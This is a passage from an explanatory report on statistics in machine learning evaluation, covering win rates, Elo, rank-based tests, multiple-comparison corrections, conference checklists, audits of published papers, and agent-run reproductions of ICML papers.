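For S this is (4 − 2)/3 = 66.7%. Both measures depend on who else is in the table. Suppose the team behind Q adds Q2, a variant that scores one point less than Q on every game:

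| Method | Average rank without Q2 | Average rank with Q2 | Win rate without Q2 | Win rate with Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.00 | 2.63 | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Q | 2.13 | 2.13 | 62.5% | 71.9% |

Q and S swap places although their scores haven't changed. On the five games that Q wins, adding Q2 moves S from second place to third. On the other three, Q2 comes last, so the other ranks stay the same. In a direct comparison, Q beats S on five of the eight games with or without Q2.

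Adding a method that comes last on every game would raise every other method's win rate without changing their order. In the original table, it would raise S from 66.7% to 75%. Win rates from papers with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have the same weakness. On a benchmark, each dataset serves as a match between every pair of methods. If two methods have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected probability that the first one wins is

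1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. When all methods have results on all datasets, fitting this model by maximum likelihood puts them in order of total wins, which is again the order of their average ranks. *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which reports Elo for four versions of one model, warns against comparing those values with its full leaderboard. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the same 68 reference entries in all its Elo calculations, which makes its own results comparable with one another.

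Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) report a win rate in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, but note that it changes as models are added. They therefore also report a skill score, which avoids this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline. The score is calculated by dividing the model's error by the baseline's error on each task, taking the geometric mean of these ratios and subtracting it from 1. For example, a model with half the baseline's error on one of two tasks and double on the other has a skill score of zero. Choosing a different baseline changes the scores but not the order of the models, unless some ratios are so extreme that the benchmark caps them.

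### Tests across datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out the tests that many benchmark papers still use. These tests treat each dataset as one independent observation, so the sample size is the number of datasets, no matter how many runs are averaged to get each score.

For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the methods by absolute size and adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. In Demšar's example, tuning one setting of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets gave rank sums of 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. The smaller sum is below 21, the highest value that is significant at the 5% level, so tuning helped. The test assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed and that a larger difference on one dataset means more than a smaller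 one on another. It does not require the differences to be normally distributed, and one extreme dataset affects it less than it would a t-test.

The sign test counts only wins, so it needs neither of those assumptions, but it is weaker. Demšar's table of critical values makes it look stronger than it is, because the thresholds given for a two-sided test are those of a one-sided test. For example, the table lists 11 wins out of 14 as significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided probability is 5.7%.

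For more than two methods, the Friedman test asks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With k methods, N datasets and average ranks R_j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4).

For the eight games this is 4.8 × (26.16 − 25) = 5.55. Demšar prefers a less conservative version,

F = (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²) = 2.1,

which is below the critical value of 3.07. The ranks on eight games are therefore too little evidence that the four methods differ at all.

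If the Friedman test finds a difference, many papers then compare the average ranks of each pair of methods. Demšar describes this procedure too, but Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In their example, methods A and B each win ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a direct test gives p = 1. When three other methods are added, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5 and the rank-based test finds a difference between them.

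The rank-based test can also miss a real difference. In a simulation where A and B really differed, a sign test detected the difference 94% of the time, but the rank-based test detected it only about 5% of the time when three much better methods were included. With real results on 54 datasets, the same two classifiers were judged different in seven of the ten possible groups of four. Benavoli and colleagues also warn that adding weaker variants of a new method widens its lead, as Q2 did for Q. They recommend testing each pair directly with the Wilcoxon or sign test and correcting for the number of tests. This is better because the result then depends only on the two methods' scores and the number of tests in the paper.

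### Twenty comparisons and the Holm correction

Suppose a paper compares a new method with 20 baselines, and the method is no better or worse than any of them. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly showing no difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Tests that share a method and datasets are correlated, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

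The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and applies that threshold to all of them. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and finds more:

1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K. If it is larger, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise declare that difference significant and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(K − 1), then 0.05/(K − 2), and so on.
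4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. It and all larger ones are not significant.

Demšar applies it to three ways of tuning the decision-tree program, each compared with the untuned version:

| Settings tuned | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | Yes |
| Minimum leaf size | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Yes |
| Pruning confidence | 0.607 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | No |

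Bonferroni would apply the threshold of 0.017 to all three comparisons and miss the second result. Holm's thresholds are less strict but still keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. If m comparisons have no real difference, at least m comparisons are left when Holm reaches the first of them, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. A false finding therefore requires at least one of those m p-values to fall below 0.05/m, and the chance of that is at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

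These p-values come from average ranks, so Benavoli and colleagues' criticism applies to them. Wilcoxon tests on the same published scores give p-values of about 0.016, 0.011 and 0.86, which lead to the same three decisions under Holm's procedure.

Corrections for multiple comparisons make real differences harder to detect. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0025 for any result to count as significant. On eight datasets, even a method that wins every time gets a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁸ = 0.0078 from a sign or Wilcoxon test, so at least ten datasets are needed. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing only the comparisons their claims depend on. A paper that introduces one method and compares it with six others needs six tests, while comparing all seven with each other takes 21. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*,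 writes that Bonferroni is overly conservative when comparisons share the same test items, as they do on most benchmarks.

### Few runs on many tasks

Demšar's tests assume that each dataset's score is reliable. In reinforcement learning it often isn't, because researchers have enough compute for only a few runs per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* measured the effect of using few runs by running five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and then drawing smaller sets from those runs. With the median over games as the summary score, it took about 25 runs per game to establish a true improvement of 25%, and about 100 to establish one of 10%. The interquartile mean required far fewer runs.

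The paper recommends intervals instead of significance tests and calculates them with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs of each game separately. Pooling the games helps because three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. The intervals were still too narrow with three runs per game but worked well with ten. For a mean, redrawing n runs shrinks the estimated variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which makes the interval about 18% too narrow with three runs and 5% with ten.

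The same method gives an interval for the probability of improvement, which is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, this probability was only 50–70% for several published improvements.

The stratified bootstrap keeps the games fixed. Shchur and colleagues instead resample the 100 forecasting tasks, so their intervals show how the result might change with a different selection of tasks. They give intervals only for direct comparisons between two models, because separate intervals don't account for both models being tested on the same easy and hard tasks. Resampling tasks requires a large enough set, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

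### What current benchmarks report

Leading benchmarks now often publish several summaries. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models by Elo with bootstrap intervals and sets the rating of a default random forest, a standard older method, to 1,000. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that many of the intervals overlap, so some neighbouring places may be ties. In June 2026 the TabArena leaderboard's second metric was "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's, averaged over datasets. Improvability measures the size of the differences, which Elo does not, but it also changes when a better model joins.

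*Beyond IID* (2026), from the same group, compares 11 models on 142 datasets. It recommends Elo by default but lets authors choose another metric that suits their question. It also publishes separate ratings for 12 overlapping subsets, which matter for the same reason as separate rates for architectures with unequal numbers of runs. Foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, did worse than tuned traditional models on time-ordered data. But 57% of the time-ordered datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and time order had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for size.

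How a study handles missing results can also affect the ranking. *Beyond IID* did not run two of the models on the largest datasets and gave them a default random forest's score there. Shchur and colleagues give failed runs the score of a simple forecast that repeats the last season. Either rule is better than dropping the dataset for that model alone, but the model's rating then partly reflects the performance of the substitute method.

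Some language model leaderboards still use a plain average. Stanford CRFM, for example, reports the results of its Arabic leaderboard by mean score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested how well such averages support a claim that one model is better. For pairs of top models on ten leaderboards, Oh checked whether the one with the better average

- led by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between tasks;
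- won on more than 60% of tasks;
- kept its lead until more than 20% of the tasks, chosen to hurt it most, were removed.

The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39%, on a language model test with 57 subjects, to 75%, on a forecasting benchmark scored by squared error. Scoring the same forecasting models on the same datasets by absolute error lowered the rate to 62%, because squaring gives more weight to a few large errors. In the invented table, P's lead over R in mean score fails all three checks. These rates show that a higher average often comes from a minority of tasks. Most published claims could still be right, because many of the pairs are close neighbours that nobody claims to be different.

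### How datasets and baselines shape published win rates

Authors choose which datasets and baselines appear in their papers. If a paper on method Q covered only games 1 to 5, Q would beat every baseline on 100% of the games instead of 63%.

Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, looked for signs of such choices in 28 feature selection papers from 1994 to 2025. Feature selection means choosing the most useful columns of a table before training a model. Ebiele and colleagues define a paper's win rate as the share of its datasets on which its new methods, taken together, beat all the baselines. The average win rate was 78% over the 25 papers that allowed the calculation.

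| Period | Average number of datasets | Average number of baselines | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

Win rates were lower in papers with more datasets and more baselines. These two counts and the number of new methods together explained 33% of the variation in win rates between papers. This is modest evidence, because three unrelated variables would explain about 12% of the variation among 25 papers by chance.

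Chance also explains part of the pattern. If all methods were equally good, one new method would beat a single baseline half the time but would beat all of seven baselines only one time in eight. Honest papers would therefore also show lower win rates as they add baselines. Testing several new methods gives a paper more chances to win. With four new methods and four baselines, one of the new methods would come first half the time by luck. One of the 28 papers had this design and a win rate of 100%. Ebiele and colleagues also mention that beating older methods becomes harder as a field matures.

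The sample probably overstates typical win rates, because Ebiele and colleagues picked well-known methods that later papers use as baselines and recorded each paper's most favourable configuration. Their clearest finding is that only six of the 28 papers report how a model does with all the columns. Feature selection has to match or beat that result to be worthwhile for accuracy, so readers of the other 22 papers cannot tell whether selecting columns improved accuracy. In the six papers that report it, the new methods beat the full set of columns on an average of 74% of datasets, compared with 85% for beating the chosen baselines. These figures do not support Ebiele and colleagues' conclusion that most new methods fail to beat the full set.

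## What do conferences and standards bodies require, and do papers comply?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for submitted papers in 2021 and now rejects papers that don't include a completed one. The checklist's section on statistics has grown from one line to detailed guidelines, and researchers disagree about whether these help.

### The NeurIPS checklist

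In NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), one line asked authors whether they had reported error bars, for example over several random seeds. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, traces how the wording changed. From 2023, authors could instead give "other information about the statistical significance" of their experiments. In 2024 the organisers added detailed guidelines, and NeurIPS (2026) keeps them almost word for word. Authors should now

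- name the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", such as the initial weights or the split into training and test data;
- explain how they calculated the error bars and what they assumed, for example that errors follow a bell curve;
- make it "clear whether the error bar is the standard deviation or the standard error";
- avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates.

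Following the third guideline removes the ambiguity in the ResNet-18 scores, where ± 0.42 and ± 0.19 describe the same five runs. The fourth guideline matters when hurt rates are low. If a method hurts in one of 20 comparisons, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

Authors may also answer "no". NeurIPS (2022) accepted this answer if authors gave a good reason, such as the amount of computing that repeated runs need. Under the 2026 instructions, a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, although reviewers see the answers and weigh them. NeurIPS is stricter on two other items, warning authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" about whether the main claims match the results or whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce them. NeurIPS (2026) also tells main track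 reviewers to check that claims are well supported, but its reviewing guidelines for that track don't mention seeds, error bars or intervals.

None of the checklist's 16 items covers results by architecture or the number of runs in each group. Under the closest items, authors should discuss the scope of their claims if they tested a method with only a few runs or datasets, give the compute for each run and for the whole project, and disclose whether failed or preliminary experiments used additional compute. A reader could sometimes estimate the total number of runs from the compute figures, but not how many used each architecture.

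The 1,000-comparison study could therefore answer "yes" on error bars and report a hurt rate of 19.5% ± 1.3 points, as long as it stated that the ± 1.3 is a standard error and assumes independent comparisons. An alert reader would then question the ± 1.3, but would still not know that 800 of the comparisons came from one network.

### Standard errors or 95% intervals?

NeurIPS allows error bars of one standard error if authors label them as such. If authors haven't verified that the errors are normally distributed, NeurIPS prefers that they report error bars of two standard errors rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for language models that write software, instead requires confidence intervals for all main results, at 95% by default.

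A standard error is compact, and readers who know the number of runs can convert it into an interval, but many will not, and the short bars make results look more certain than they are. Doubling the bars still falls short of a 95% interval when there are few runs. Even if scores follow a bell curve, two standard errors on each side cover the true average 88% of the time with five runs and 82% with three. For the ResNet-18 scores, the doubled bar would be ± 0.37, while the 95% interval is ± 0.52. NeurIPS's preferred label is accurate because "two standard errors" does not specify a confidence level, but many readers will take it to mean 95%.

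Readers can judge a difference between two methods from an interval for that difference, but not from whether the methods' error bars overlap. With many runs per method and equal standard errors, two bars of one standard error that just touch correspond to p = 0.16, and two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to p = 0.006. A reader who uses overlap as a 5% test will therefore find too many differences with standard-error bars and too few with 95% intervals.

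Papers are sometimes unclear about what their error bars show, according to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Error bars*.

### Other checklists and standards

NeurIPS has a separate track for benchmarks, datasets and evaluation methods. NeurIPS (2026) asks the track's reviewers to judge the "statistical soundness" of new evaluation methods and the rigour of new benchmarks, but its criteria for these two types of paper don't mention seeds, intervals or subgroups. The track is stricter about code, since authors must submit working code if their main contribution is a reusable tool, and must justify leaving it out if their paper is more analytical.

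The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference is older but comes closer to asking for run counts. It asks authors for the exact number of training and evaluation runs behind any result that involved multiple experiments, such as a search over settings, and for the validation score behind each test score. With these two figures, readers can see how many tries a method had and how well the winner did on the data used to select it. But a single total doesn't show how many runs each architecture had.

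Ortin's standard covers repeated runs of a finished model, not retraining. Researchers should report the average score (quality), the standard deviation between runs (stability) and the confidence interval for the average (uncertainty). They should also state how many times they ran the model and how they decided when to stop. Ortin recommends setting a target width for the interval in advance, starting with a minimum number of runs, and adding more until the interval reaches that width or the budget runs out.

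For example, Ortin describes two hypothetical models with nearly the same average success rate, 0.53 and 0.54, but standard deviations of 0.175 and 0.344 between runs of a whole benchmark. An interval of ± 0.05 would take about 50 runs for the first model and about 185 for the second. A fixed number of runs would be more than the first model needs or too few for the second. However, the rule may lead a researcher to stop too early if the first few runs agree by chance, as the first three seeds did on two of the *CRAX* tasks. The minimum number of runs must therefore be large enough to give a reasonable estimate of the spread.

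| Document | Seeds and runs | Uncertainty | Unit of analysis | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | Source of variation, but no run count | Error bars, intervals or tests; "no" allowed with a reason | Not asked, though authors state their assumptions | Not asked |
| NeurIPS criteria for benchmarks and evaluation methods, 2026 | Not mentioned | General "statistical soundness" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
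| ACL checklist, 2021 | Exact number of runs | Summary statistics, such as variance or error bars | Not asked | Not asked |
| *SafeLLM4SE*, 2026 | Number of runs and how researchers chose it | Intervals for all main results, 95% by default | Researcher chooses | Separate results for each technique |

Two other documents deal more directly with how far a result generalises. REFORMS, published by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, is a list of 32 questions for researchers who use machine learning in other sciences. The questions cover uncertainty estimates and where researchers do not expect their findings to hold. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding report on statistical models for AI evaluation. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, and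 uses mixed-effects models to estimate the latter. A team that tests three architectures must similarly choose whether to draw conclusions about those three or about architectures in general.

### What audits have found

Compliance is hard to judge from checklist answers alone, because authors write the answers themselves. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues point out that conferences rarely verify these answers. The team drew 100 empirical papers at random from the NeurIPS 2025 main track and had an AI agent compare each paper's claims with its code. A second pass then tried to refute each problem the agent had found.

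Of the 100 papers, 87 had released code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The 95% interval for that 8% share is about 4% to 15%. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between a paper's description and its code, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial. Most of the reported problems are therefore real, but the check did not measure how many the agent missed. These figures cover code and not the reporting of seeds or error bars.

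In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined experimental design and statistics in a narrower field: studies that predict which parts of a program are likely to contain faults. They estimated that researchers had published about 1,585 such experiments between 2019 and 2023, and checked a random sample of 101 papers for nine issues in design and reporting, such as failing to test a model on unseen data.

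Destefanis and colleagues found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. About 45% of the papers used formal statistical inference, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Almost half gave too little information for others to reproduce the experiment easily. The study counted issues that few experts would dispute and left out contested topics such as the use of p-values, so the high count doesn't merely reflect a preference for one school of statistics. But the papers come from many journals and conferences in one specialised field, so the figures may not apply to the main machine learning conferences.

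Reporting has improved over time, though checklists may not be the reason. A June 2026 analysis of 56,800 publications found that the share of papers sharing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The estimated share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period, based on the papers' documentation rather than reruns of the experiments. The improvement began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, which suggests a broader move towards open science. However, a field-wide trend can't rule out that checklists sped up the improvement later.

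NeurIPS has also tried helping authors comply. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which authors volunteered 234 papers for a language model to check against the checklist before the 2024 conference. Volunteers are probably more careful than the average author, so the trial can't show what such an assistant would do for all submissions.

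### Recht's objection

Recht's main complaint is that nobody has explained why the statistical guidelines would improve NeurIPS papers, or shown whether they do. Recht argues that regulators have a clear reason to require statistical tests before they approve a drug, but that a conference has no comparable reason. The organisers called their checklist an experiment but had no control group. By July 2025 the checklist had grown to 3,800 words, about twice its original length.

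Recht considers the 2021 question about repeated runs reasonable, because many learning algorithms are random and a reader should know whether a result is stable, as in ordinary image classification, or highly variable, as in reinforcement learning on a simulated robot. He objects to the rules added later. If a researcher runs a program ten times, Recht sees no benefit to anyone in a proper account of normal approximations.

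He gives three further arguments. First, some benchmarks are so small that readers can look at the answers themselves, such as a mathematics competition with 15 questions, where a machine that solves even one has done something interesting. Second, the field's major advances, such as the Adam optimiser and attention, came from researchers' intuition and not from statistical testing. Third, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose the assumptions behind their error bars but does not require them to release their code. Recht attributes this to the conference's dependence on private companies, which write a substantial share of its papers.

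The argument about small benchmarks holds for claims such as "a machine solved this problem", which need no confidence interval. A claim that one method is better than another usually does need one. If two models each solve about half of 15 questions and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 18 percentage points. A lead of two questions, or 13 points, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and looking at the answers will not strengthen it.

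The history of successful ideas is also less persuasive than it seems. Researchers remember Adam and attention because thousands of others tried them and found that they worked. Many other ideas also felt right but didn't work. Statistics mainly helps researchers tell the two kinds apart sooner and with fewer trials.

Recht has a stronger case when he says that nobody has tested the rules. The June 2026 analysis is consistent with his view, since openness increased before the checklists appeared. But the rules differ in what they require of authors and how much they help readers. Stating "standard deviation over five seeds" takes five words, and without them a reader can't interpret the number. The preference for "two standard errors" over "96% confidence" helps readers much less.

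The statistician Andrew Gelman replied that he doesn't want to tell researchers what to do, but that proposals to reform science are not necessarily bad. He values preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, "for the science, not the p-values", but would not make it compulsory. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, quotes this reply and strongly agrees. Recht wants few mandates, and the only one he supports is stronger norms of openness for code, data and models.

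Open code would help with many of the problems that error bars can't reveal, such as a bug or a baseline tuned less than the new method. But most of the NeurIPS 2025 papers that Iversen and colleagues audited had code, and most of that code was incomplete. Open code also doesn't show how much a result depends on the seed unless someone does more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos discovered how unstable their Greek language model was only by retraining it.

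### What happens when a result fails

Published claims can be hard to correct, as a dispute about min-p sampling shows. Min-p is a method for choosing among a language model's likely next words. A paper at ICLR 2025 claimed that it outperformed other sampling methods across benchmarks and temperatures (settings that control randomness). Schaeffer (2026) describes a much larger test on grade-school mathematics problems, which covered nine models, four sampling methods, 31 temperatures, six settings per method and three seeds, and took about 6,000 GPU-hours. When every method had the same number of settings to try, all performed about equally well, so min-p's apparent advantage had come from unequal tuning.

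The paper's authors added omitted data and withdrew figures on how widely people used the method, but by Schaeffer's account they did not change their main conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues contacted the conference chairs, who advised them to post a comment on the paper's review page. A question about error bars would not have exposed this problem, because both sides could report precise averages and still disagree about what made a fair comparison.

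In 2025, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* proposed a more formal way to challenge published papers. It argues that flawed papers at top conferences waste later researchers' time and give others an incentive to do less rigorous work, especially when the papers win prizes. One of its examples is a prize-winning 2022 paper on privacy that other researchers publicly contested.

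NeurIPS now has something similar. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) makes an existing event, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an official track on a trial basis. Researchers first submit their study to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviews it in full. If the journal accepts it, the track's organisers check only whether it fits their scope. They welcome confirmations and partial replications as well as failed replications. The call includes no procedure for correcting or marking the original paper, so readers who find only that paper may never learn of the critique.

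The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers, to be presented in Sydney on December 10. They include the critique of min-p by Schaeffer and two co-authors, which won an Outstanding Paper Award, and the code audit by Iversen and colleagues, which won the Best Paper Award. In two cases, the organisers accepted two separate studies of the same original paper, which is valuable because one failed replication may be the replicator's mistake. But 16 studies can cover only a tiny part of the machine learning papers published in a year.

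### Reproducing ICML papers with coding agents

In a much larger effort, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited the public to use AI coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference. The event ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants chose a paper, had an agent test its claims one by one, and published the experiments in a logbook. An automated judge then rated each claim as verified, falsified, tested only at "toy" scale or inconclusive.

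In the 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Abubakar Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives these results:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

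Participants chose their papers, so these shares may not hold for the whole conference. The total of 35,908 claims probably counts a claim again each time another team tested the same paper, because it averages 5.3 claims per logbook, about the same as in the logbooks of the two leading participants. The number of different claims may be closer to 12,000.

The 23% is also sensitive to mistakes by the agents or the judge. If every paper made five true claims, and each claim had an independent 5% chance of being mistakenly falsified, about 23% of papers would still have at least one falsified claim. The actual error rate is unknown, but it's above zero because later review disproved some of the falsifications. Other falsifications identified real problems, and Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a training loss that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation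 distorted by padding (filler added to make inputs equally long). Several authors confirmed the problems and began corrections.

The scoring may also have influenced the results. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy-scale reproduction and none otherwise. Because the first two earned equal points, teams had no incentive to agree or disagree with a paper. But the scoring rewarded a definite verdict over "inconclusive", which is often the right answer when a team can afford only one run.

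Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), lists details to record for each experiment, including the hardware, command, configuration and scale, but not the number of seeds. A sample entry compares a measured F1 of 0.841 with a published 0.843 and describes the difference as "within noise" without estimating the noise. With the seed spread that Verma measured, a faithful rerun could differ from a published single run by up to 14 points. An agent that doesn't know the spread between seeds can therefore mistake an ordinary difference for a falsification.

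Disagreements between teams can still be informative. According to a reply to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, the same automated judge had marked 405 claims in 240 papers as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of ProCreations' 267 falsified claims, 142 had been marked "verified" for another agent.

In one of these cases, a mathematical result was supposed to hold for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 on networks of 60 different widths and found that the result failed. Another team tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. That team also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge rated each logbook on its own evidence, so both verdicts were reasonable, but only ProCreations had tested the endpoint, where the result was most likely to fail.

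## What should the report of a large study contain?

Two tables, a statement of the weights and a data file would give readers the information that the conference checklists leave out. The example report below adds invented details to the study of 1,000 comparisons.

### A model report

The team tests its method on five image datasets and measures accuracy in percentage points. In the main group, every architecture uses one standard training recipe. A sweep adds 16 other recipes for the convolutional network and two for the transformer. The plan has 1,050 comparisons, each with its own baseline run, for a total of 2,100 runs.

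| Architecture | Experiment group | Seeds per cell | Planned | Finished | Diverged | Excluded | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Main | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Convolutional network | Recipe sweep | 10 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 50 | 750 |
| Transformer | Main | 10 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Transformer | Recipe sweep | 10 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| State-space model | Main | 10 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
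| All | | | 1,050 | 1,043 | 7 | 50 | 1,000 |

Readers need the planned number of runs because missing runs are rarely a random sample. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit of a language model study, obtained 557 of its 627 planned outputs. A model that failed on a prompt was likely to fail on it again, so the remaining data slightly favoured models that finish their tasks.

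The 50 excluded comparisons all come from one recipe, in which a configuration error left the method switched off, so both runs in each pair gave the same score. Krishnamachari recommends showing results with and without exclusions if the exclusions noticeably change the headline result. These don't, since including the 50 ties would lower the convolutional network's hurt rate only from 10% to 9.4%. The seven diverged comparisons still count as hurts because the method made training fail.

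The report should also account for interrupted runs. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested small coding agents in an experiment that needed 4,620 jobs. The paper lists 4,644 started jobs. Faults such as a server running out of memory stopped 24 of them, which Nguyen reran. In the variant with the largest effect, counting the interrupted jobs as failures would have changed the estimate only from −2.1 to −2.2 points.

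The results table has one row per architecture, so that no architecture's result disappears into an average:

| Architecture | Mean change (95% interval) | Standard deviation of the change across seeds | Hurts (95% interval) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | +0.64 (0.61 to 0.67) | 0.5 | 80 of 800, 10% (8% to 12%) | −1.0 |
| Transformer | +0.03 (−0.17 to 0.23) | 1.2 | 75 of 150, 50% (42% to 58%) | 3 diverged; otherwise −3.2 |
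| State-space model | −1.40 (−1.94 to −0.86) | 1.8 | 40 of 50, 80% (67% to 89%) | 4 diverged; otherwise −5.4 |

A note under the table should say that the means and standard deviations leave out diverged runs, and that the intervals apply to new seeds but not to new datasets, recipes or architectures.

The report should include the worst case because an average can hide failures. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained one language model 59 times to detect false answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below 0.70, the lowest score they considered acceptable. The mean was 0.88, a score almost no run had. They also surveyed the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models. Only three included results from more than one training run, and none included how often training fails.

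Finally, the report should state how it weights the architectures. The team weights them equally because it doesn't know which ones readers will use, and it states that it chose these weights before training. It also reports the pooled figures for comparison. Here the mean change is a gain of 0.46 points when pooled but a loss of 0.24 points with equal weights.

### Rewriting the headline

"The method hurt in only 19.5% of 1,000 comparisons" is arithmetically correct, but 800 of those comparisons come from the architecture with the lowest rate. An accurate version takes two sentences:

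> The method hurt in 10% of 800 comparisons on a convolutional network, 50% of 150 on a transformer and 80% of 50 on a state-space model. With each architecture weighted equally, the hurt rate was 46.7% (95% interval for these three architectures: 42% to 51%).

The new version omits "only", which is there to reassure readers, and the total of 1,000, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. It also limits the interval to the three architectures, because three are too few to predict the rate on a fourth. Krishnamachari similarly rewrites a claim about job scheduling, replacing "improves mean latency by 60%" with a range from 63% to 92% and adding the number of seeds, the loads tested and the conditions under which the advantage shrinks.

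These two sentences belong in the abstract, since many readers will read nothing else. If there is room for only one figure, it should be the range from 10% to 80%. The main text should include both tables, the weights, the reasons for exclusions and the source of variation behind each interval. Results for each dataset and recipe can go in an appendix, and individual runs in a data file.

### What readers can recover from two published reports

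Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, fine-tuned five language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They compared training on problems that share the target's solution method with training on problems that share its topic. Sharing the method was better by 8.2 to 16.2 points, depending on the model, with an equally weighted average of 10.8 points.

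The paper reports each model's gain, so readers can do calculations that it leaves out. Without Qwen, the model with the largest gain, the average gain is 9.5 points. Treating all five models as a sample of similar models gives a 95% interval of about 6.9 to 14.7 points for the average gain. Goudarzi and colleagues give no interval for the average, which is consistent with their statement that it describes only the models they tested.

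They also state that their intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training seeds. Readers can estimate the seed variation because they print results for all 15 combinations of model and seed. The pooled standard deviation across seeds is 0.9 points, so an average over three seeds has a standard error of 0.5 points. That is about as large as the standard error from the test problems for every model except Qwen. Intervals that covered both sources would be up to 1.4 times as wide for those four models and would still be far above zero.

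However, a reader can't calculate a hurt rate for individual comparisons, because the paper gives averages over the targets and over the seeds but not the difference for each comparison. There are 60 comparisons, from five models, three seeds and four target topics and methods. All the averages are positive, but one of the smaller ones, 2.8 points, could include a seed with a loss. The reproducibility statement points to summary tables and doesn't mention a file of runs.

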